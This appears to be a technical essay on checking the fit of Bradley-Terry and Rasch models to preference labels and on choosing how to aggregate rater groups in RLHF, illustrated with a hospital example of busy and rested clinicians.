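A posterior predictive check is one way to look for misfit without specifying an alternative model. Developers fit the model using Bayesian inference, which gives many plausible sets of weights instead of one. They simulate a dataset from each set of weights, then choose a statistic and check whether its value in the real data is unusual compared with its values in the simulated data.

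For example, the contextual model treats all rested seniors as identical. If 40 of them make ten comparisons each, with a 62% chance of choosing the thorough answer in each comparison, the share of thorough answers each senior chooses should have a standard deviation of about 0.15 across the group, and rarely more than 0.19. If the observed standard deviation is 0.21, the seniors differ among themselves in ways the model ignores. A correlation of 0.1 between labels from the same person would produce about this much spread, so this check can reveal a latent group inside a recorded one.

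The check's usefulness depends on the statistic. The overall share of thorough choices would not help, because fitting the model makes the simulated share match the observed one. The check also tends to be too lenient, because it tests the model on the same choices used to fit its weights. Simulating the choices of raters held out of the training data reduces this problem.

### Testing the Bradley-Terry form itself

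Other tests ask whether any set of scores could have produced the data. In a Bradley-Terry model, the probabilities around a loop of three responses multiply to the same number in both directions:

P(A beats B) × P(B beats C) × P(C beats A) = P(B beats A) × P(C beats B) × P(A beats C)

The earlier pool of half attentive raters and half guessers violates this rule. It prefers A to B and B to C 69% of the time each, and A to C 74% of the time. The left side is 0.69 × 0.69 × 0.26 = 0.12, and the right side is 0.31 × 0.31 × 0.74 = 0.07.

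*The Bradley–Terry condition is L1-testable* (Georgakopoulos and Tyros, 2016) gives a randomised algorithm that distinguishes preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry formula from those the formula cannot even approximate. The algorithm's running time doesn't grow with the number of items. Georgakopoulos and Tyros describe the obvious test, fitting the scores and then checking every pair, as rather inefficient.

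With real data, part of any gap comes from chance, so a test needs a threshold. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, propose two ways to set one. Analysts can simulate data from many random Bradley-Terry models, with the same number of comparisons as in the real data, and take the 95th percentile of the test statistic. Or they can shuffle the real data by swapping results for others that the formula makes equally likely, such as replacing a loop where A beat B, B beat C and C beat A with the reverse loop.

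The two methods gave similar thresholds on sports results. One-day cricket matches between eight national teams failed the test over most time spans, partly because of a strong home advantage. American football results fitted well over a few years but failed over longer periods, as expected when teams improve and decline. Preference data could fail for similar reasons, since a rater's situation can favour one kind of answer and preferences can drift.

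However, these tests are close to useless on most preference datasets. Singh and Davidov prove that their tests have no power if the comparisons form a tree, with no loops. In reward modelling, a typical response appears in only one comparison, so there are no loops. Splitting one rater's ranking of several responses into pairs creates loops, but those pairs are always consistent with each other. For the tests to be useful, several raters would have to judge the same three or more responses. The hospital's example has only two answers, so the pooled model would pass any test of this kind while being wrong about all four kinds of clinician.

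Where there are loops, the choice of test can greatly affect the chance of detecting the problem. In one of Singh and Davidov's simulations, their own test detected it 82% of the time, compared with 8% for a classic 1940 test that counts cycles. They also tested nine seasons of professional basketball and rejected the standard form in every one. Eight of the nine rejections would remain after a Bonferroni correction.

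A test can fail even when there are no groups, because the formula's logistic curve may be the wrong shape. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* addresses this problem by alternating between fitting the scores and refitting the curve, requiring only that a larger score difference never lowers the predicted chance of winning. In the pool of attentive raters and guessers, a curve that levels off at 25% and 75% reproduces all three percentages exactly. The hospital couldn't tell from anonymous choices whether half its raters were guessing or every rater followed this flatter curve.

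### Fit statistics for individual raters

Psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental attributes, has its own tools for finding raters who don't fit. Many come from the Rasch model, which gives the chance of a correct answer as σ(ability − difficulty), the same logistic formula with a person and a question in place of two responses. Its two main fit statistics are

outfit = average of (y − p)² / (p × (1 − p))

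infit = sum of (y − p)² / sum of p × (1 − p)

Both have an expected value of 1. A value of 1.2 means 20% more variation than the model predicts, and 0.8 means 20% less (*Measuring student understanding in quantum computing*, 2026).

Infit gives more weight to close calls than outfit does, so a single choice against a confident prediction affects it less. Suppose the model gives the favoured answer a 70% chance on each of 49 pairs, and a clinician's choices vary as much as it predicts. Both statistics are then 1. If the clinician goes against a 98% prediction on a 50th pair, outfit rises to 1.96 and infit to 1.09.

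These statistics are good at finding careless raters. If the model gives rested juniors an 82% chance of choosing the thorough answer and one of them guesses, that junior's infit will be about 2.4. A junior who always picks the thorough answer will have an infit of about 0.2. But on pairs where the model predicts 50%, every choice gives an infit of 1, so a test for carelessness needs some pairs where the model predicts a clear favourite.

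For the same reason, infit and outfit can completely miss a group with different preferences. The pooled hospital model predicts 50% for everyone, so every clinician has a perfect infit of 1. Under the workload-only model, the juniors' infit is about 0.79 on quiet shifts and 1.21 on busy ones, which averages to 1.00. Both statistics square the residuals, which discards the direction that revealed the misfit in the basic check.

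Researchers also disagree about which infit values are bad. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) reviewed items with an infit of 1.30 or more, but did not treat a value below 0.70 as a reason to delete an item. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) accepted anything from 0.5 to 1.5, but required raters to meet this standard on all 11 aspects of language learners' writing that they scored. Only 12 of the 80 raters did. This rule can remove most raters even if few are bad. If the aspects were independent and raters had an 84% chance of passing each one, only 15% would pass them all.

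### Language models as misfitting raters

Many developers now use language models as judges, and several 2026 studies have applied these statistics to them. *Toward Scalable Audio Description Quality Control* (2026) had people and vision-language models rate descriptions of video for blind viewers. Misfit was sporadic among the people, but some models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, fitted badly on several of the qualities they rated.

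In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 small open-weight models score 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They fitted one Rasch-type model to these scores and another to the scores of eight people, allowing for how severe each rater was and how hard it was to score well on each quality. They then measured how much each summary's ratings still differed from those the fitted model predicted.

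People and language models agreed moderately about which summaries were good, with a correlation of 0.37, but much less about which ratings were hard to predict (0.15). The language models' ratings were harder to predict on consistency with the source article, and people's were harder to predict on coherence. Excluding raters with an infit or outfit outside the range 0.5 to 1.5 left the first correlation at 0.37 and lowered the second to 0.11, so a few bad raters did not cause the weak agreement. Cong and colleagues caution that large residuals could reflect disagreement among raters, a flaw in the model or structure that the model leaves out.

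High agreement between raters does not guarantee good measurement either. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate social media comments with a ten-question survey on hate speech. The models agreed well on the question about violence (0.758, where 1 is perfect), but a higher choice among its five answer options did not reliably mean a more hateful comment.

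Analysts in the Rasch tradition treat bad fit as information about the questions or the raters, and try to fix those rather than add terms to the model. Machine-learning developers usually change the model. The Rasch approach makes sense if a survey question is confusing, but it would be a mistake to discard busy clinicians' ratings because they don't fit a pooled model.

### Differential item functioning

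Differential item functioning means that two groups respond differently to an item even after analysts match them on the overall quality being measured. Test designers check for it to find exam questions that are unfairly hard for one group. For a reward model, the items would be pairs of responses or types of pair. A hospital could fit shared scores, add a term for each combination of group and type of pair, and see which terms differ from zero. The hospital might find that juniors and seniors agree on pairs that differ in accuracy but disagree on pairs that differ in length.

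Sachdeva and Boudol used terms like these to look for questions on which a language model rated more harshly or leniently than its general severity would explain. They also checked whether ratings changed with the order of the questions or the identity group a comment targeted. The language models differed systematically from people in all three respects. When a rater compares two responses, the rater's general severity cancels out, but a reaction to one kind of content remains if only one response contains it.

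The method needs some items that work the same way for both groups. If juniors and seniors disagreed about everything, there would be no neutral way to match them. The method also needs enough judgements of each type of pair from each group, and every extra type adds to the number of tests.

### Signs that raters' judgements are shifting

All the checks so far need a recorded group or context. A hospital without workload records can still look for patterns in time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list the traces they would expect in preference data if strain shifts raters' judgements, which is still a hypothesis:

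- One rater's choices drift within a session.
- Many raters' choices change together around a shared event, such as new instructions, a policy change or a surge of distressing prompts.
- Without rater IDs, the choices still jump at particular dates, or drift on some topics and not on others.

In place of the missing records, they suggest using timestamps, which show how long a session has lasted and how long the rater paused between judgements, and the share of sensitive prompts in a rater's recent work, which gives a rough measure of exposure. The timing of shifts in a rater's choices may also help show where the strain comes from. If it comes from the comparisons themselves, choices should shift within a session as distressing prompts accumulate. If raters carry it over from other work, such as content moderation, the shift should follow their earlier assignments after a delay.

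Plotting a model's residuals against time is better than plotting the raw choices, because residuals account for changes in which pairs the raters saw. If a junior's shift starts quietly and ends in a rush, the pooled model's residual for the thorough answer would fall from about +0.32 to −0.12. To look for the effect of a policy change, the hospital could compare the mean residual over 200 comparisons before the change with the mean over 200 after it. The standard error of the difference would be about 0.05, ignoring clustering. The hospital should choose the date in advance, because searching every day of the year would turn up jumps by chance.

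Neither pattern proves that the raters' state changed, because new instructions are supposed to change choices, experienced raters may leave, and practice can look like fatigue. Showing the same few pairs at the start and end of sessions would rule out changes in the material. Psychometric rater models usually assume that a rater's severity and consistency don't depend on the order of the ratings. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) relaxes this assumption. For comparisons, the change in consistency matters more, because severity applies equally to both items and cancels out.

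A shift that affects all raters all the time can't be detected from their judgements alone. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that if the held-out judgements come from the same strained raters as the training data, the reward model will predict them well and the evaluation will look fine. Detecting the shift would require judgements from people working in other conditions.

### Different values, different readings or carelessness

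Suppose a model predicts that pharmacists will choose the thorough answer 65% of the time, but they choose it 50% of the time. The residual of −0.15 doesn't show why. The pharmacists may value brevity more than other clinicians do, they may have taken "better" to mean "quicker to check against a prescription", or they may be guessing.

Guessing is the easiest explanation to rule out, with repeated comparisons or pairs that differ only in accuracy. The other two are harder to separate, because a pharmacist with an unusual reading of the instructions can apply it consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. They recommend tests of differential item functioning, factor analysis across groups or interviews about how raters understood the criteria. The statistical methods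 can locate the disagreement, but explaining it usually takes an interview or a trial of new wording.

Ghafouri and colleagues consider personalisation appropriate when groups have different values, but would improve the instructions when groups read them differently. If the hospital added a term for pharmacists to its reward model without finding out why their ratings differed, pharmacists could end up getting short answers because of an ambiguous word on the rating form.

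## Choosing whose judgement the trained system follows

A contextual model gives the hospital a separate score for each answer in each situation, so someone has to decide which scores to train on. Pooling the labels settles this choice without anyone noticing. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a system trained on pooled labels from unrepresentative contractors follows an implicit rule for combining those labels rather than society's preferences.

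### Four systems from the same scores

The clinicians' score difference (thorough minus brief), averaged over juniors and seniors, is +1.0 at low workload and −1.0 at high workload. If low and high workload are equally common, the overall average is 0. The table shows what each choice produces if the starting model gives both answers equally often and β = 0.5. The last two columns show how much the average score of the system's answers changes for each kind of clinician.

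| Judgement the system follows | Difference used in training | Trained system's odds | Change for rested clinicians | Change for busy clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own situation | +1.0 or −1.0 | 7 to 1 for the answer that suits the shift | +0.38 | +0.38 |
| Rested clinicians | +1.0 | 7 to 1 for thorough | +0.38 | −0.38 |
| Busy clinicians | −1.0 | 7 to 1 for brief | −0.38 | +0.38 |
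| Average of both | 0 | Even | 0 | 0 |

Matching the user's situation is the best choice if clinicians' choices reflect what is good for them. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user, each of whom values only one of two responses. A system that treats everyone alike can satisfy half of them on average, while one that is given the user's type can satisfy them all. Their method trains one system that takes group membership as an input. It gives every group a guarantee relative to the best fixed mix of responses for that group, even when groups overlap. In a test where Claude Haiku 4.5 played personas and rated six answers about why the sky is blue, the worst-off group's distortion was 1.07 with their method and 1.36 with Nash learning.

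Halpern and colleagues warn that personalising a system can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. Shirali and colleagues suggest that a single system may be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

The hospital could instead fix a reference condition, such as raters being rested. Rested raters would have time to read both answers and check the facts, and the system's behaviour would no longer depend on who was on duty when the labels were collected. But busy clinicians would get answers chosen for someone with more time.

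Averaging suits a system that can't tell users apart, but the hospital has to state its weights. It could count each clinician equally or each question equally, for example. If busy shifts produce 60% of the questions, counting each question equally gives 0.4 × 1.0 − 0.6 × 1.0 = −0.2, which favours the brief answer. If the average is 0, the system gives each clinician the less suitable answer half the time, rather than a medium-length answer.

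Finally, the hospital could give more weight to expertise. If seniors get a weight of 0.8 and juniors 0.2, the difference becomes +0.7 on quiet shifts and −1.3 on busy ones, so the average over both falls from 0 to −0.3. Favouring seniors makes sense when the answers differ in accuracy, which seniors may judge better, but less so when they differ in length, because a senior's experience doesn't change how much explanation a junior needs.

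### Mistakes and needs

Whether to match busy clinicians' preferences or correct for their workload depends on why their choices change. A tired clinician might prefer the brief answer because they failed to notice that it leaves out a drug interaction, which is a bias the system should correct. Another might notice the omission and still prefer the brief answer because reading the longer one would delay treatment, and the system should respect that need.

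The choices alone can't distinguish them. High workload lowers the score difference by 2.0, from +1.0 to −1.0. Suppose part of this drop, t, is the real cost of reading a long answer on a busy shift, and the rest, m, is value that the rater overlooked. The data show only that

t + m = 2.0

Let t be the part of the thorough answer's drop in value, from +1.0 to −1.0, that comes from the burden of reading it on a busy shift. The answer's actual value to a busy clinician is then 1.0 − t. If t = 2.0, the system should follow the busy clinicians' choices and use −1.0. If t = 0, it should use +1.0 on every shift. The brief answer is better for busy clinicians only if t is greater than 1.0, meaning that the reading burden accounts for more than half of the drop.

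To separate the two, the hospital needs other evidence. It could point out the omission to busy raters and see whether they change their minds, or ask them to review their choices after a rest. The review isn't conclusive, because rested people may forget how little time they had. The hospital could also use the pairs of equally long answers suggested earlier for detecting noise. If busy clinicians choose the wrong answer on these pairs more often than rested ones do, they are missing errors. Patient outcomes would also help, but they raise the same causal problems as in detecting suppression bias.

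The hospital can take the weights for different features from different rater groups. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 1.5 for rested raters and 0.5 for busy ones, while thoroughness has weights of +1.0 and −1.0. For a busy user, the system must choose between an accurate, thorough answer and an inaccurate, short one. With the busy raters' weights, the thorough answer's advantage is 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, so the system chooses the inaccurate one. If the hospital takes the accuracy weight from rested raters and the thoroughness weight from busy ones, the advantage is 1.5 − 1.0 = +0.5, so the system chooses the accurate answer. In the bilinear model, the hospital would do this by setting the interaction between workload and accuracy to zero and keeping the one between workload and thoroughness.

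Some errors are serious enough that no preference should count in their favour. The position paper *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues for a non-negotiable objective floor, and accepts that this floor would rule out many preferences people actually have. A hospital could apply this by excluding any answer that contains a dangerous dose before considering whether people prefer shorter or longer answers.

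### Why comparisons favour a weighted average

Even if the hospital trusts every group's choices, it still has to combine them when everyone gets the same system. Shirali and colleagues prove that comparisons strongly limit how it can do this. They require a rule to rank responses the same way for every set of scores that fits the choices. Under weak technical conditions, the only rules that qualify are affine:

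combined score = b + w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Here r₁ and r₂ are the groups' scores for the response, w₁ and w₂ are fixed weights, and b is a constant.

Comparisons determine each group's scores only up to an added constant, so adding 5 to all of the seniors' scores must not change the combined ranking. If this holds for every constant and every group, a given change in the groups' scores must have the same effect on the combined score wherever the scores started. If the rule for combining scores also meets a condition such as continuity, it must be affine, meaning a weighted sum of the groups' scores plus a constant.

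This excludes max-min, which picks the response whose lowest score from any group is highest. In the hospital example, the four kinds of clinician score the thorough answer +1.5, −0.5, +0.5 and −1.5 relative to the brief one. If every group scores the brief answer 0, the thorough answer's lowest score is −1.5, so max-min picks the brief answer. If every group scores the thorough answer 0 instead, the brief answer's lowest score is −1.5, so max-min picks the thorough one, even though both sets of scores predict the same choices by the clinicians.

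Shirali and colleagues consider equal weights the natural choice and say that unequal weights need a strong justification. They accept that the choice is a matter of policy and that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. An equally weighted average can still protect a minority if the minority's preferences are strong enough, as in the Pell Grant example.

The theorem leaves some ambiguity in averaging, because noise in raters' choices can still distort the weights. If juniors choose less consistently than seniors, a model that ignores this will give juniors less influence than their stated weight.

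### The case for protecting the worst-off group

Supporters of max-min object that an average can leave one group badly served as long as others gain enough. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but an egalitarian would choose the first. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that when a single averaged objective under-serves minorities, the objective itself is the cause, and fixes after deployment do not remove that cause.

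Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) turned the egalitarian view into a training method in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They sort raters into groups with a form of expectation-maximization (EM), fit a reward model to each group, and repeatedly adjust the system to help whichever group currently has the lowest average score. To show why this is needed, they had GPT-4 simulate two groups with different preferences. When the groups were equally large, one shared reward model predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was ten times larger, the model predicted 72% of its choices but only 42% of the smaller group's, which is worse than guessing.

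With the same pair of groups, the max-min system beat the untrained model in 57.5% of comparisons judged by the first group's preferences and 60.0% of those judged by the second's. For a system trained on a shared reward model with the 10-to-1 mix, the figures were 55.1% and 45.1%. But the max-min system seems to have had evenly split training data, so the fairer comparison is with a shared reward model trained on equal groups, which reached 56.0% and 52.0%. There were only 50 test prompts, so each figure has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

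Max-min also works best when groups want compatible things. In a smaller experiment, most simulated users wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones, and the max-min system wrote short, positive reviews. The hospital case is harder because an answer can't be both thorough and brief.

Supporters of max-min can avoid the arbitrary zero point by measuring each group's gain from a shared baseline, such as the starting model. Any constant added to a group's scores then cancels. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only rules that judge a response by the groups' scores for that response alone. But if the starting model gives both hospital answers equally often, any change makes some clinicians worse off, so max-min would leave the model unchanged.

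Another way is to assume a form for the scores that fixes the zero point. Halpern and colleagues describe results for models in which a score is a weighted sum of known features. One comparison per rater is again too few, but under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater give enough information about the distribution of preferences to pursue any welfare goal.

Small groups, which max-min is supposed to help, are harder to serve. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with different group sizes and found that the minority needed to supply about 20% of the data before it did roughly as well as the majority. With less data, the minority's own reward model was too inaccurate. Their method has all groups share learned features, with separate weights for each group, and raised win rates by up to 20% over the original method. They also prove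 that, in their setting, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose ideal system would spread its answers most evenly, so max-min may end up serving the group with the mildest preferences instead of the one suffering most.

#### Training on the worst group's loss

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a version of DPO that minimises the highest log loss of any group, to protect the group whose choices the model predicts worst. During training, a group's weight grows as its losses accumulate. The loss depends only on score differences, so the arbitrary constants in the scores cancel.

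If the model must use one score difference for everyone at the hospital, a difference of 0 minimises the highest group loss. The benefit of this choice is that it does not depend on the mix of shifts in the data. The pooled model's difference, by contrast, moved to −0.36 when busy shifts supplied 70% of the labels.

But a group can be hard to predict without being badly served. If the model had all four true differences right, its log loss would still be 0.66 for rested seniors and busy juniors, compared with 0.47 for the other two groups. Training would keep adding weight to the first two groups, whose losses are high only because their preferences are weak.

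In a test on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, the method improved both loss and accuracy for the worst-served country. Ramesh and colleagues say it offers little advantage when groups are balanced and equally easy to learn. They also acknowledge that focusing on the worst group may be too conservative and may lower average performance, so they provide a setting to balance worst-group performance against the average.

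### When the system doesn't know the user's situation

Matching depends on how busy the user is. The system could estimate this from the staffing schedule or the number of waiting patients, but the estimate will sometimes be wrong. If it is right 80% of the time and the system treats it as certain, the system gains 0.38 on 80% of questions and loses 0.38 on the rest. The average gain is 0.23, about 60% of what it would be if the estimate were always right.

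The hospital could also give clinicians a button for short answers. Or the system could always put the recommendation in the first two lines and the reasoning below, which gives busy clinicians most of what they want without the system having to identify who is busy. Improving the set of possible answers may help more here than improving the rule for choosing between two of them.

### Privacy of rater data

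To fit a contextual model, the hospital must record who made each judgement and in what circumstances. A manager could use the same records to see which clinicians make mistakes when tired. Removing names may not help much, since a label such as "senior pharmacist, night shift" can identify one person. Merging small groups protects their members, but the hospital then cannot check whether the system serves each group well. Privacy therefore conflicts most directly with max-min, which aims to improve results for the worst-served group.

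One partial solution is to add random errors to the workload records. If 20% of the entries are wrong, nobody can be sure from one record that a clinician was busy, but a hospital that knows the error rate can still correct its estimates. The hospital would need about three times as many comparisons to measure the gap between quiet and busy shifts with the same precision.

### Raters who misreport

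Clinicians who know how the hospital will use their choices may exaggerate their preferences. Suppose three clinicians have score differences of +1.0, +0.5 and −0.9, where a negative difference favours the brief answer. The average is +0.2, but if the third clinician chooses as though the difference were −3.0, the average falls to −0.5 and the system switches to the brief answer. Clinicians may also misreport their context if the rule depends on it. If the hospital trains only on rested raters, a busy clinician who wants short answers has a reason to claim to be rested, so staffing records are safer than self-reports.

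*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods, including max-min, give raters reasons to misreport their preferences. It also proves that, for one method that maximises average welfare, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by claiming a strong preference about a feature that nobody, including that rater, cares about.

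Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any method that never rewards lying can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible average welfare. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one randomly chosen rater, as its main example of a rule that resists misreporting. Nobody gains by lying under this rule, but one busy senior could end up deciding the length of everybody's answers.

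Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise based on medians. They estimate each rater's feature weights separately, take the median for each feature, and allow for uncertainty by planning for the worst plausible values. This greatly reduces the incentive to lie if each rater supplies enough varied comparisons and the system can adjust its features independently. In the example with three clinicians, the median stays at +0.5 however strong a preference the third reports, whether that strength is exaggerated or real.
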